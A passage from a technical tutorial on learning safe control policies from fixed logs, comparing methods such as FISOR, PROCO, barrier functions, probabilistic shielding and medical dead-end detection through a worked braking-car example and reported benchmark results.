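To avoid the useless solution, Castellano and colleagues give the learner some states known to be safe, such as a pendulum balanced upright. They train a classifier on these states and on transitions that lead to failure, recompute the labels with the new classifier, and repeat until the labels stop changing.

In a test on the pendulum, a policy that chose at random among the permitted actions was almost perfectly safe. The discounted value was as safe only with a threshold stricter than zero, which left the policy fewer actions, and there is no simple general rule for choosing that threshold. However, the learner in this test collected its own data. The theorem is weaker for a fixed log because its proof needs the equation to hold for every state and action, and we can check it only for the recorded ones.

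### How a wrong region shows

If the learned feasible region is too small, few or no actions are permitted, so the policy falls back on the least dangerous one and collects almost no reward, though its safety record looks excellent. FISOR's result on the swimming robot, a reward of −0.04 with no violations, fits this pattern. An engineer can check the log for this problem before testing the policy. If a logged car came to a stop without crashing, every state on its path was feasible, at least if the dynamics are deterministic, so any positive V_h on that path is a false alarm. If false alarms are common, the penalty for a violation may be too large, or safe actions may be too rare in the log.

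A region that is too large causes violations near its edge, typically after a series of actions that all passed the test. The engineer can use the recorded crashes to check for this too, by counting how many steps before each crash V_h turned positive. In the run from (20, 7), it should be positive from the start. If it turns positive only two steps before the wall, it has wrongly marked four dangerous steps as safe. Sometimes V_h is right to turn positive late, because some drivers could have stopped until their last mistake. But if it turns positive about the same number of steps before many different crashes, the discount is the likely cause, and the engineer should raise γ or the penalty and train again.

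## Finding the safe actions in a log without violations

The methods so far identify danger by working backwards from recorded violations. If a log has no violations, every action passes FISOR's test, and only the reward influences the policy. Information about which actions are unsafe then has to come from outside the log.

### Two worlds with the same log

Suppose no driver in the log ever accelerated at (6, 3) or reached (2, 4). In one world, a car that reaches (2, 4) travels two more units before a gravel bed stops it without damage. Accelerating at (6, 3) is then worth 4 + 0.9 · 2 = 5.80, slightly more than the 5.61 for coasting. In another world, there is no gravel and the car hits the wall. Everything else is the same, so these drivers produce the same logs with the same probabilities in both.

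A learning algorithm computes its policy from the log, so it also produces the same policy in both worlds. If that policy accelerates at (6, 3) with probability p, it crashes with probability p where there is no gravel. Where there is gravel, it gives up an average of 0.19 · (1 − p) in value. No choice of p makes both losses zero. A log a thousand times longer wouldn't help, because the same drivers would still never accelerate there, and neither would a larger network. If an algorithm gives the right answer in one of the worlds, that is because of an assumption its designer made, perhaps without noticing. (A long clean log does put a bound on how often its operators fail, but not on how often a policy that acts differently will.)

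The risk is avoidable, because a policy that always coasts at (6, 3) is safe in both worlds and loses at most 0.19. The cautious choice is therefore to take only actions the operators took, but whether this is enough depends on where those actions lead.

### What a clean log can prove

In a deterministic world, an action in a given state always has the same result, so repeating a logged action leads to the next logged state. Suppose that the log contains no unsafe states, that every run ends with the car standing still, and that a standing car can stay where it is. A policy that starts in a logged state, always picks an action logged in its current state, and stays put where a run ends will never leave the logged states, even if it switches between runs. We can therefore conclude that all logged states are feasible and all logged actions are safe, without needing examples of crashes.

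A policy learned from a log without violations can still be unsafe. Some runs end before anyone can tell how they would have turned out, and the policy has to generalise to states between the logged ones. When outcomes are random, one harmless result also doesn't show that an action is always harmless.

### Runs that a supervisor cut short

*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains that some robotics runs are unfinished because people stop the robot when it is about to hit an obstacle. The last recorded state breaks no rule, but the robot's momentum would soon have carried it into the obstacle.

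Here is a small log of this kind for the braking car.

| Run | Recorded states and actions | End of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (9, 3) coast, (6, 3) coast, (3, 3) brake, (1, 2) brake, (0, 1) brake, (0, 0) | car standing |
| 2 | (6, 2) coast, (4, 2) coast, (2, 2) brake, (1, 1) brake, (1, 0) | car standing |
| 3 | (9, 3) accelerate, (5, 4) brake, (2, 3) | supervisor stops the car |

The log contains no violation, but run 3 could not avoid one after its first step, because accelerating at (9, 3) needs 10 units of distance and the car has only 9.

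The values learned from run 3 depend on how the program treats the end of the run. If the program treats it like a time limit, the target includes an estimated value for (2, 3), a state with no recorded action. A network that has learned the correct 2.90 for (3, 3) will probably output something similar for (2, 3). The estimated value of accelerating at (9, 3) is then 4 + 0.9 · 3 + 0.81 · 2.90 = 9.05, although the true value is 1.03. Since the estimate is higher than the 8.05 for coasting, the learned policy accelerates and, with no supervisor present, crashes on the fourth step.

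If the program sets the future value to zero instead, accelerating is worth 6.70 and the policy coasts. This works only because the task happens to reward distance. In a task that penalizes every second, a future value of zero makes ending the run early look better than continuing.

Labelling the supervisor's stop as a violation solves the problem. With h = +1 at (2, 3) and γ = 0.9, the reachability value is 0.80 for braking at (5, 4) and 0.62 for accelerating at (9, 3), while coasting at (9, 3) stays at −1. A nervous supervisor will cause some false alarms. For example, a stop at (3, 3) would rule out coasting at (6, 3), even though run 1 shows that the car can still stop from there. Comparing each stop with other runs that passed through the same state can help identify these false alarms.

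### States between the logged ones

Real distances and speeds almost never repeat exactly, so a policy on a real machine almost always acts in states slightly different from the recorded ones. Its actions also differ slightly from the operators'. *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing (2025)* warns that a small deviation from an expert in an unsafe direction can leave a system unable to stay within its constraints. At (3, 3), braking slightly less hard than the expert is enough to cause this.

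Xue and colleagues measured the combined effect of unfinished runs and generalisation. They removed the violations from the logs of 17 simulated robot tasks and trained policies on the rest. Plain imitation and FISOR both exceeded the cost limit on all 17 tasks, with average costs of 4.44 and 10.70 times the limit respectively. FISOR probably did worse because it favours high-reward actions, and in these tasks the fast or direct route is often dangerous.

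### PROCO: a written rule and a learned model

PROCO, a method by Xue and colleagues, gets the missing information from a written description of what is unsafe. A language model turns this description into a short program that labels states. A learned dynamics model then predicts which untried actions would lead to states the program labels unsafe. An existing method such as FISOR learns its hazard values from both the real transitions and the predicted violations.

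The language model receives the safety rule, an explanation of each number in the robot's observation, and an instruction to be a little more cautious than the rule. It then writes a program that flags samples as unsafe. PROCO checks that the program flags all 100 unsafe samples that Xue and colleagues set aside for this purpose, and between 10% and 30% of the safe log. If the program fails either check, the language model receives the percentages and writes a new version, up to ten times.

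In one task, a robot has to push a box without coming within 0.3 metres of a hazard. The first program used a threshold of 0.3 metres and flagged only 2% of the safe log. The second used 0.6 metres and flagged 40%, and the third used 0.45 metres. For a walking robot with a speed limit, a margin of 5% caught 98 of the 100 unsafe samples. The other two were missed because the observation contains only the speed at the end of each step, and the robot may have been faster in between. The final version used a margin of 15%.

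PROCO trains seven networks to predict the next state and keeps the best five as its dynamics model. Starting from a logged state, it takes the current policy's action, adds random noise, and predicts a single step. If any of the five predicted states breaks the written rule, the step counts as a violation. PROCO keeps only these predicted violations and uses them only to train the hazard values. It trains the reward values and the policy on the real log, so errors in the model can't introduce false rewards.

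The car example shows why such short predictions need a cautious rule. At (2, 3), braking leads to (0, 2), which breaks no rule yet, so a one-step prediction misses the danger. A stricter rule that counts any moving car within one unit of the wall as crashed would expose the danger in one step, but it would also forbid the last steps of runs 1 and 2, which were safe. Under this rule, the best permitted driving from (6, 3) stops two units short of the wall and earns 3.71 instead of 5.61.

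Xue and colleagues prove that PROCO's update gives every unrecoverable state a positive hazard value under three conditions: a violation follows within a fixed number of steps, the true next state is always among the model's predictions, and γ is large enough. They acknowledge that learned models rarely meet the second condition. A weaker theorem allows for prediction errors, but its guarantee gets worse with each additional step between the unrecoverable state and the violation. Using a margin to bring the boundary closer reduces the number of steps, which is another reason to use one.

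### What PROCO achieved

Xue and colleagues combined PROCO with FISOR and with two other offline safe methods, CAPS and LSPC.

| Method | Reward alone | Cost alone | Tasks within the limit | Reward with PROCO | Cost with PROCO | Tasks within the limit with PROCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0.50 | 10.70 | 0 of 17 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 15 of 17 |
| CAPS | 0.38 | 4.96 | 1 of 17 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 12 of 17 |
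| LSPC | 0.38 | 6.99 | 2 of 17 | 0.19 | 1.44 | 8 of 17 |

The drop in cost is large for all three methods. But the limit is 10 units of cost per episode, so an average of 0.60 still means about six units per episode. Xue and colleagues aim for zero cost, which FISOR with PROCO achieved on only two tasks, both of which require a robot to run within a speed limit.

Reward also fell sharply. With PROCO, FISOR's reward was below 0.1 on nine of the 17 tasks, and zero or slightly negative on some, so part of the improvement in safety probably comes from the agent doing little. The results are more encouraging on the two zero-cost tasks, where the rewards were 0.48 and 0.52.

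A few recorded violations don't seem to be enough to replace PROCO. When Xue and colleagues put back a random 10% of the unsafe data, FISOR's average cost was still about 6.9, compared with about 0.75 with PROCO. Leaving PROCO out became a reasonable choice only when all the original violations were restored, since it then gave more reward but somewhat less safety.

They also changed parts of the method one at a time.

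| Version of FISOR with PROCO | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| complete | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| no dynamics model | 0.19 | 1.27 |
| rule labels only the predicted states | 0.17 | 1.01 |
| no noise in the predicted actions | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| no instruction to be cautious | 0.17 | 1.51 |
| no checks on the written program | 0.15 | 1.45 |
| predictions five steps long | 0.15 | 4.41 |
| predictions also train the reward values and the policy | 0.05 | 0.58 |

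Most of the improvement comes from the rule. Without the dynamics model, PROCO only relabels the real log, and this alone lowers the average cost from 10.70 to 1.27, about 93% of the full reduction. The model still matters for individual tasks, because without it only seven of the 17 stay within the limit.

Long predictions were most harmful in the navigation tasks. When the model predicted five steps ahead, the cost on one of these tasks rose to more than 13 times the limit, while all five speed-limit tasks stayed within it. Xue and colleagues attribute the difference to how hard each robot's surroundings are to predict. An engineer could measure the model's error on held-out runs before deciding how many steps ahead to predict.

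The complete method uses 100 unsafe samples, so the row without checks is the closest to a log with no violations. In that version, only eight tasks stayed within the limit. This estimate is slightly pessimistic because the version also drops the check on the safe log, which is still possible without unsafe samples. The choice of language model mattered less. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave nearly the same average cost as the default o4-mini, and DeepSeek R1 gave an average cost of 0.97.

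### How realistic the cleaned logs are

The 17 logs came from a benchmark whose trajectories violate the constraints to varying degrees. Xue and colleagues deleted the unsafe data but deliberately kept states with different levels of feasibility, including unrecoverable ones. The resulting logs resemble those from a robot laboratory where a person stops each run just before a collision.

The benchmark is much less like a well-run data centre or chemical plant. Careful operators turn back long before the boundary, so their logs contain few doomed states, which helps imitation. But their logs also contain few examples of how the system behaves near the hazard, which a dynamics model needs. The benchmark may therefore exaggerate both how badly imitation would do on a careful operator's log and how well a learned model would do.

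PROCO's target of flagging 10% to 30% of the safe log could also cause problems. The target makes sense if a fair share of the log lies close to a hazard. If the operators always stayed far from hazards, the language model would have to widen the margin until it covered normal operation, and the policy would learn to avoid ordinary states.

Deleting violations can distort the log if outcomes are random. If an action causes a crash half the time and somebody deletes the records of the crashes, the action succeeds every time in the remaining records. A real log can have the same bias if a company stores incidents in a separate database.

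The benchmark rules are also unusually easy to write down because they concern distances and speeds that the robot can observe. Xue and colleagues point out that PROCO can't work if the rule depends on something missing from the observations, and that it doesn't yet work with camera images.

### Treating the edge of the data as the hazard

If nobody can write a rule, the learner can treat familiar behaviour as safe and unfamiliar behaviour as dangerous. Lim and colleagues do this with the soft target described earlier, which favours actions that a safe behaviour policy is likely to take. On FrozenLake, a small grid with holes in the ice, their learned policy reached the goal more often than the behaviour policy did. It also balanced a pole perfectly in a task with two possible actions. With continuous actions and a behaviour policy estimated from a dataset, it was too cautious and performed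 poorly, which they attribute to errors in the estimate. They also concede that a policy fitted to safe data may still leave the safe states.

Checking one action at a time has a further weakness, which Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, set out to fix. An action can be common in the log and still lead to a state where no action is common. Suppose that in a larger log, accelerating at (9, 3) makes up 5% of the records, and coasting there and every later pair on that path make up at least 2% each. A threshold of 1% permits both actions. Kang and colleagues instead score an action by the rarest state-action pair on its best continuation:

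G(s, a) = max{−log P(s, a), min over a′ of G(s′, a′)}

P(s, a) is the density of the pair in the log. This is the reachability recursion with rarity in place of the hazard. Coasting gets a score of at most −ln 0.02, or 3.9. Accelerating leads to (2, 3), where the log contains no actions, so its score is infinite. The method therefore rejects run 3 without information about the supervisor's intervention.

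In practice, a fitted density model gives some probability to neighbouring states, which makes the difference less clear. The score also does not distinguish between runs that ended because the recording stopped and runs that ended in an emergency.

Kang and colleagues prove that a system can remain indefinitely among pairs below any chosen score, assuming exact densities and deterministic dynamics. How useful this is depends on who or what controlled the system during logging. In one example, the system drifts away from its resting point unless corrected. It could stay within only a tiny part of the densest region when the log came from random actions, but within most of it when the log came from a noisy controller that kept correcting the drift. The approach therefore seems better suited to logs from plants under steady automatic control than to logs of exploratory driving. Staying close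 to the data doesn't ensure safety, which Kang and colleagues describe as a separate goal.

*State-Constrained Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hepburn, Jin and Montana, 2024) relaxes the restriction by requiring only that the policy stay among logged states, so an untried action is acceptable if it leads to one of them. This fits the earlier proof, because how a system reaches a state doesn't affect whether it can stay safe from there. However, Hepburn and colleagues developed the idea to improve reward. It needs a correction for safety because the log can also contain doomed states, such as (5, 4) in run 3.

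The correction is to remove dead ends. The state (2, 3) is removed first because it has no recorded continuation. This makes (5, 4) a dead end too, since it leads only to (2, 3), so it is removed next. The table compares these tests on four actions, using the three-run log and a world without gravel.

| Test | Accelerate at (9, 3) | Brake at (6, 3) | Accelerate at (6, 3) | Brake at (4, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
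| the truth | unsafe | safe | unsafe | safe |
| the action is in the log | permitted | rejected | rejected | rejected |
| the next state is in the log | permitted | permitted | rejected | rejected |
| the rarity score is finite | rejected | rejected | rejected | rejected |
| the next state is in the log and not a dead end | rejected | permitted | rejected | rejected |
| the stopping formula holds | rejected | permitted | rejected | permitted |

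Removing dead ends avoids both fatal actions and still lets the car brake at (6, 3), which no driver in the log did. It requires a dynamics model for at least one step to predict where an untried action leads.

### Barriers around the data

Some methods fit a barrier function to the boundary of the logged data and use it to correct an existing controller. *In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (2023) requires only safe trajectories. According to Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, the method trains a policy to imitate the log and samples random actions in each logged state. If the imitation policy assigns an action a low probability, the method treats the predicted next state as unsafe when fitting the barrier.

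This can label good states as dangerous. No driver braked at (6, 3), so (4, 2) would count as a hazard, although run 2 passes through it safely. Tabbara and Sibai found this kind of conflict in a two-dimensional navigation task where the logged paths ran close together. The barrier reduced an imitation controller's collisions from 21.8% of runs to 3.4%, but the share of runs that reached the goal fell from 96.2% to 9.6%. On a swimming robot with a speed limit, the barrier raised the average cost of five controllers from 1.49 to 5.10 times the limit. These tests come from the developers of a rival method, but the results are consistent with the warning in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions* that nothing guarantees the system will stay near its data.

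The competing method, the conservative control barrier function, adapts the penalty from conservative Q-learning. For each safe logged state, a dynamics model predicts the states that randomly chosen actions lead to, and training lowers the barrier's values at those predicted states. Other terms in the loss keep the values high at logged safe states. In the navigation task, the imitation controller had no collisions and reached the goal in 95.4% of runs. On the swimming robot, the average cost fell to 0.59, while the reward fell only from 0.32 to 0.30.

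However, Tabbara and Sibai train their barrier on states labelled unsafe as well as safe. Without the unsafe labels, the penalty would be the main thing lowering the barrier's values, and the boundary would presumably follow the edge of the data, regardless of where the real hazard was. They also offer no formal guarantee.

A barrier also changes which states the system visits. Ravula and Ramesh (2026), in *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning*, used labelled collisions to train a barrier for a simulated robot arm. The arm succeeded in 75.6% of attempts with one fixed obstacle but 33.0% with random obstacles. They attribute the failures to training data from a planner that ignored obstacles, since the planner corrected by the barrier moved through different states.

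### Inferring the rule from what experts avoid

Density methods treat anything rare in the log as dangerous, but operators also avoid safe states that serve no purpose. Inverse constraint learning uses the reward to try to separate the two. If an action would earn a high reward and competent operators never take it, it is probably unsafe.

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) analyses a method that infers a safety rule from expert behaviour in repeated rounds. Each round trains a learner to maximise reward under the current guess at the rule, then changes the guess to penalise states that the learner visits and the experts don't. After one exact round that starts with no rule, a state's penalty score is the logarithm of the learner's share of visits divided by the experts' share. If the learner spends 10% of its time in a state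 where the experts spend 0.1%, the score is ln 100, or about 4.6. If both visit the state equally rarely, the score is close to zero.

The inferred set contains the unrecoverable states as well as the unsafe ones. An expert who avoids crashes has to avoid (2, 3) as reliably as the wall, and Qadri and colleagues prove that safe demonstrations alone aren't enough to distinguish unrecoverable states from unsafe ones. This is a drawback for locating the wall but convenient for safe value learning, since the safe action set has to exclude every action that leads to an unrecoverable state.

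The proof assumes that the experts visit every recoverable state at least occasionally. Qadri and colleagues tried to approximate this in a simulation with about 200 start and goal combinations around a circular obstacle. The inferred regions resembled the true ones for both an agile car and a sluggish one. The researchers attribute the remaining errors to states the experts rarely visited.

If the expert drivers don't know about the gravel bed, they won't accelerate at (6, 3), and the method will infer a danger that doesn't exist. It will also miss a real danger if the learner never tries the dangerous action, because then there is nothing to contrast with the experts' caution.

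The inferred unsafe region also depends on the machine that produced the log. Qadri and colleagues show that a region learned from a sluggish car makes an agile one needlessly cautious. Conversely, a region learned from a car with strong brakes leaves out states from which a car with weak brakes can't stop. A planner that looks far enough ahead can allow for these missing states, but a check of only the next state would not.

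The main obstacle to offline use is that each round needs a newly trained learner to act in the environment or a good simulator, which a log can't replace. Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, infer a barrier from recordings that contain the experts' states but not their actions. They treat the experts' states as safe and the learner's as unsafe, and assume that the experts keep some minimum distance from danger. Their method reduced collisions, but the robot still learned by acting. *SafeMIL* (2025) works offline if someone can pick out a few bad runs from an existing log. It uses these and a large number of unlabelled runs to learn to avoid what the bad runs have in common.

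### Choosing an assumption

The choice depends mostly on what the people who ran the system can still provide.

1. Find out why each run ended, and mark every takeover as a hazard unless another run passed through the same state and stopped safely. If this produces many hazards, the log contains enough information for the methods that learn from violations.

2. Ask whether anybody can state the safety rule in terms of recorded variables. If they can, and the physics is well understood, compute the safe actions directly. Otherwise, combine the rule with a learned model, a margin and one-step predictions. Check the rule against old incident reports, and compare the reward at several margins to find out whether the policy is safe only because it does nothing.

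3. If there is no such rule but the log comes from long runs under steady control, keep the policy among logged states and remove the dead ends. The policy can then recombine what the operators did but can't go far beyond it.

4. If there is a reliable simulator, a known reward and demonstrations of many different tasks, infer the rule from what the experts avoided. An engineer should look at the inferred region before anyone uses it, because a region that the experts avoided out of habit looks the same as a dangerous one.

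5. If none of these applies, keep the existing controller and ask an experienced operator to judge the untried actions that a learned policy would prefer. Each answer rules out one of the possible worlds that the log could not.

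## Random outcomes and small counts

In the car example so far, an action in a given state always had the same result. On a real road, braking that works on most days fails on ice. Under the earlier strict definition of a safe action, even a one-in-a-million chance of a skid makes an action unsafe, which soon leaves no safe actions. Someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the learner has to estimate each action's risk from however many records the log contains.

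### The risk that a sign test accepts

FISOR has no setting for the acceptable risk, but its test on the sign of the reachability value implies one. Suppose an action leads to a crash on the next step with probability p, and otherwise to a state from which the car can stay safe for good. With h = −1 before a crash and +1 after it, the discounted target is 2γ − 1 if the car crashes and −1 if it doesn't. A squared-error fit settles on the average:

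Q_h = −1 + 2γp

With γ = 0.99 and a crash probability of 40%, Q_h is −0.21. Because this is negative, the action counts as safe, as would an action with any crash probability up to 1/(2γ), about 50.5%. More data wouldn't help, because −0.21 is the correct value of Q_h.

The tolerance comes from the two labels. If safe states have h = −m and unsafe states have h = M, the average is −m + γp(M + m), and an action passes when

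p ≤ m / (γ(M + m))

FISOR's benchmark labels of −1 and 25, with γ = 0.99, give a tolerance of 1/(26 · 0.99), or 3.9%. This figure resulted from tuning the label, and nobody chose it as an acceptable accident rate. In a separate experiment, where FISOR imitated skilled simulated driving without reward information, Zheng and colleagues set the unsafe label to 1, so the tolerance was about 50%. Tolerating only one crash in a thousand would require an unsafe label of about 1,009, which would cause many more false alarms. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that probabilistic constraints can be difficult for FISOR.

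The tolerance is also higher for crashes further in the future. With the benchmark labels, an action passes with a 3.9% chance of a crash on the next step, or a 10.5% chance of a crash 100 steps later.

Small risks can also add up, because the test is applied to each action separately, on the assumption that the safest possible driving follows. If a safe alternative is always available, a policy can take a 3% risk at every step and pass every time. Its probability of crashing within 100 steps is then 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%.

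FISOR averages over the results of each action before it compares actions. V-OCBF, the barrier method described earlier, skips this averaging, so it gives lucky results more weight than unlucky ones. If a state has only one action, the labels are −1 for a crash and +1 otherwise, and τ = 0.9, that action would count as safe until its crash probability reached about 90%.

### How many records a probability needs

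A more direct approach is to estimate the crash probability itself and compare it with a stated limit. An engineer can defend such a limit, but the estimate is unreliable when the counts are small. If ten drivers took an action and none crashed, the observed risk is zero, but a true risk of 26% would still produce no crashes among ten drivers about one time in twenty.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives a margin of error. Suppose the log contains N independent records of one state-action pair. The true probability of a given result lies within

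η = √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) )

of the observed share, except with a probability of at most δ. The table uses δ = 0.001 and assumes that 3% of the recorded attempts at braking on an icy road ended in a crash.

| Records of this pair | Half-width η | Highest plausible crash probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.195 | 22.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.062 | 9.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.019 | 4.9% |
| 38,000 | 0.010 | 4.0% |

Halving the margin takes four times as many records, so a margin of one percentage point needs about 38,000 records of a single pair. Real logs are much less even, but if a million transitions were spread evenly over the toy car's 504 pairs, each pair would have about 2,000 records and a margin of 4.4 points.

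Hoeffding's inequality, however, requires more records than necessary when events are rare. If none of about 760 records ended in a crash, an exact binomial calculation at the same confidence gives an upper limit of 1% on the crash probability. The exact calculation is therefore better for showing that an action is very unlikely to cause a crash.

### A shield built from counts

A shield removes actions judged unsafe before the policy chooses, and it normally needs a model with known transition probabilities. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build one from a log. They also need to know which states are unsafe, which target states the system should reach, and which transitions are possible. The method has four steps:

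1. Count how often each action led to each possible next state, and put an interval around each observed share. Impossible transitions keep a probability of exactly zero.
2. For every state and action, calculate the worst-case chance of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state first.
3. Remove every action for which this chance is not above 1 − θ, where θ is the tolerated risk.
4. Improve the operators' policy, using only the remaining actions.

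The calculation in the second step resembles value learning. The value V is 1 in target states and 0 in unsafe ones. Everywhere else,

Q(s, a) = min over T of the sum over s′ of T(s′) · V(s′), with V(s) = max over a of Q(s, a)

The minimum is taken over all transition probabilities T that fit inside the intervals and add up to 1. Suppose an action led to the target in 60% of the records, to a state with value 0.9 in 30%, and to a hazard in 10%. Using these shares as the probabilities gives a value of 0.6 + 0.3 · 0.9 = 0.87. With 1,520 records and δ = 0.001, the margin is 0.05, so the least favourable probabilities are 55%, 30% and 15%, and the value is 0.82. With 380 records, the margin is 0.1 and the value falls to 0.77. If θ is 0.2, the shield keeps the action with the larger log and removes it with the smaller one, although the observed shares are the same.

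The guarantee holds only if all the intervals are correct at once. Galesloot and colleagues allow a total error probability of 0.1 and divide it equally among the transitions. One of their test problems has 50 states, four actions and four possible results per action, so it has 800 transitions and δ is 0.000125 for each. At 100 records, the margin widens only from 0.195 to 0.22, because it depends on δ through a logarithm. The true system then has a probability of at least 90% of lying inside every interval, and if it does, every permitted action meets the limit.

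The 90% is only approximate when counts are small, because the intervals in Galesloot and colleagues' experiments are centred on estimates that include a few invented counts for every possible result, while Hoeffding's inequality applies to the plain observed shares. To keep the calculation manageable, they also ignore risks already taken, so risks can add up as they do with FISOR. Ten permitted risks of 20% in a row give an 89% chance of failure.

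### What the shield needs to know

Knowing which transitions are possible is a strong assumption. If the engineer's list leaves out a tyre failure, the shield treats tyre failures as impossible. But the assumption also helps with logs that contain no violations. If the list includes a transition to a hazard and the log has no records of the action, the interval for the transition's probability spans almost all of 0 to 1, and the worst-case calculation uses a probability near 1. In the car example, the shield would reject accelerating at (6, 3) unless someone had ruled out the crash in advance.

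The theorem also requires a feasible threshold, meaning that every state has at least one permitted action. Unrecoverable states and states with too few records break this condition, and the guarantee doesn't cover them. When no action is permitted, the method allows the action whose chance is closest to the limit, along with any others whose chances are within a small distance of that action's.

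This fallback probably matters a great deal in the largest test problem, a simplified Pacman game with 118,000 states and a limit of 1%. The error probability has to be divided among at least 472,000 transitions, so a margin of 0.01 would require more than 80,000 records of a single state-action pair. Close to a ghost, the fallback must determine the agent's choice far more often than the limit does.

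*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar fallback and compares the worst-case shield with an optimistic one, which assumes the most favourable probabilities in each interval. If three of 100 records of icy braking are crashes, the optimistic crash probability is almost zero and the worst-case probability is 22.5%. An optimistic shield may suit a learner that can gather more data and correct its mistakes, but with a fixed log it would approve actions that nobody has tried.

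### Keeping the operators' habits where data is thin

The fourth step uses SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping), an algorithm from 2019. The baseline is the behaviour policy, which the program can estimate from the log. If an action has fewer records than a set minimum, SPIBB keeps the probability that the operators gave it. SPIBB gives the rest of the probability to the highest-valued action among those with enough records.

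Suppose the log has ten records at (6, 3), in which the drivers braked four times, coasted four times and accelerated twice. If SPIBB needs more than three records of an action to change its probability, it leaves accelerating at 20% and gives the remaining 80% to coasting. The new policy earns more reward than the old one but still accelerates towards an unavoidable crash one time in five. "Safe" in the algorithm's name means only that the new policy is unlikely to earn much less than the baseline.

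Galesloot and colleagues therefore apply the shield to the baseline first. They set the probability of accelerating to zero and split its 20% equally between braking and coasting, so that each has 50%. Both have enough records, so the improvement step moves all the probability to coasting. If coasting had too few records, it would stay at 50%. Either way, the policy never accelerates there.

Their minimum of more than three records, or seven in one of the problems, is very low. Four records with δ = 0.001 give a margin of 0.97, which barely narrows down a probability between 0 and 1, so the guarantee that reward won't fall much below the baseline must also be loose.

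### Results over 1,000 logs

Galesloot and colleagues tested the method on four problems:

| Problem | States | Hazard | Tolerated risk θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random transition tables | 50 | five trap states | 0.2 |
| Wet Chicken, a boat on a river | 26 | a waterfall | 0.2 |
| Frozen Lake | 64 | holes in the ice | 0.2 |
| Pacman | about 118,000 | two randomly moving ghosts | 0.01 |

One study generated 1,000 logs of each size, trained a policy on each log, and calculated the average performance across all the runs and across the worst ten. The worst runs matter more for safety because someone working with real data has only one log and can't know whether it is an unlucky one.

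They tested shielded and plain versions of SPIBB and of DUIPI, an older algorithm that lowers the value of actions with uncertain results. With small logs, the shielded versions generally did better, both on average and in the worst 1% of runs, but the difference mostly disappeared with large logs. The difference was clearest in Pacman, where the shielded versions' worst 1% of runs beat the plain versions' average at every log size.

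On Frozen Lake with little data, neither the shielded policies nor the plain versions reached the goal. The shielded policies avoided the holes and earned just above zero, while the plain versions fell in. In the random problems, even the shielded policies started slightly below zero, because many actions there carry some risk of ending in a trap.

These results measure safety only indirectly. Only unsafe states carry a negative reward, so a policy with a negative score must sometimes enter them, but a policy can also enter them and still score above zero. Counts of violations would have been more informative. The shielded versions also use the list of possible transitions, which the plain algorithms don't, and some of the improvement may come from that extra information.

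In some of the test problems, the shielded baseline with a fixed limit θ performed worse as the log grew. More data narrows the intervals, so more actions fall under the limit, including some that the wider intervals had excluded. An engineer who chooses θ on a small log should therefore choose it again when the log grows.

### Dead ends in intensive care

In hospital records, outcomes are uncertain and many treatments are rare. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) took the view that such data can't show which treatment is best, so in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* they used it to find treatments to avoid. They call a state a "dead end" if the patient will die whatever the doctors do.

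The method learns two value functions without discounting. The first, Q_D, uses a reward of −1 for death and zero for everything else, so −Q_D(s, a) is the probability of death after treatment a if the patient receives the best possible treatment from then on. This probability combines the chance that the treatment kills the patient or leads to a dead end with the chance that the patient dies later despite the best care. The second, Q_R, uses a reward of 1 for recovery and estimates the best achievable chance of it. The discount can be left out because every stay ends in death or discharge, and without it a distant death counts as much as an immediate one.

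To make a treatment policy secure, Fatemi and colleagues limit the probability of choosing a treatment to 1 + Q_D(s, a). The policy can choose a treatment with an 80% chance of death at most 20% of the time. This is much weaker than a shield, because the policy can still choose a treatment with a 10% risk up to 90% of the time, even when a harmless one exists. If a patient has only two options, each with an 80% risk, the limits add up to 40%, so no policy can satisfy them, since the probabilities must total 100%.

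The data came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. The 19,611 patients had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and 1,881 died. Each four-hour step of a patient's record contained 44 measurements and one of 25 treatments. Each treatment paired one of five dose levels of intravenous fluid with one of five dose levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

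A red flag meant that −Q_D was at least 0.25 and Q_R at most 0.75. For a patient's state, Fatemi and colleagues used the median over the 25 treatments, because the best value might come from a treatment with hardly any data. This makes the estimate more stable, but a state with one good treatment and 24 bad ones would also get a flag. They also added extra records of deaths to every training batch, because deaths were rare. This makes death look more likely than it was, so an output of 0.25 doesn't mean a 25% risk.

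Among test patients who later died, the method flagged more than 12% of the treatments given 24 hours before death, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. It classified 2.7% of these patients as being in a dead end 48 hours before death, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%. The test group contained 282 patients who died and 2,660 who survived. If all of them had records that early, the 48-hour rates correspond to about eight correct flags and five false ones. Even with a very low false-positive rate, a large share of the flagged patients can survive.

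Persistent flags were more informative. About a third of the patients who died kept a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of the survivors. The estimated values began to fall four to eight hours before the first flag, while doses of fluid and vasopressors rose sharply. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that the choice of treatment may have contributed to the decline. Doctors may also have raised the doses because they saw that patients were getting worse.

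### Chance is different from ignorance

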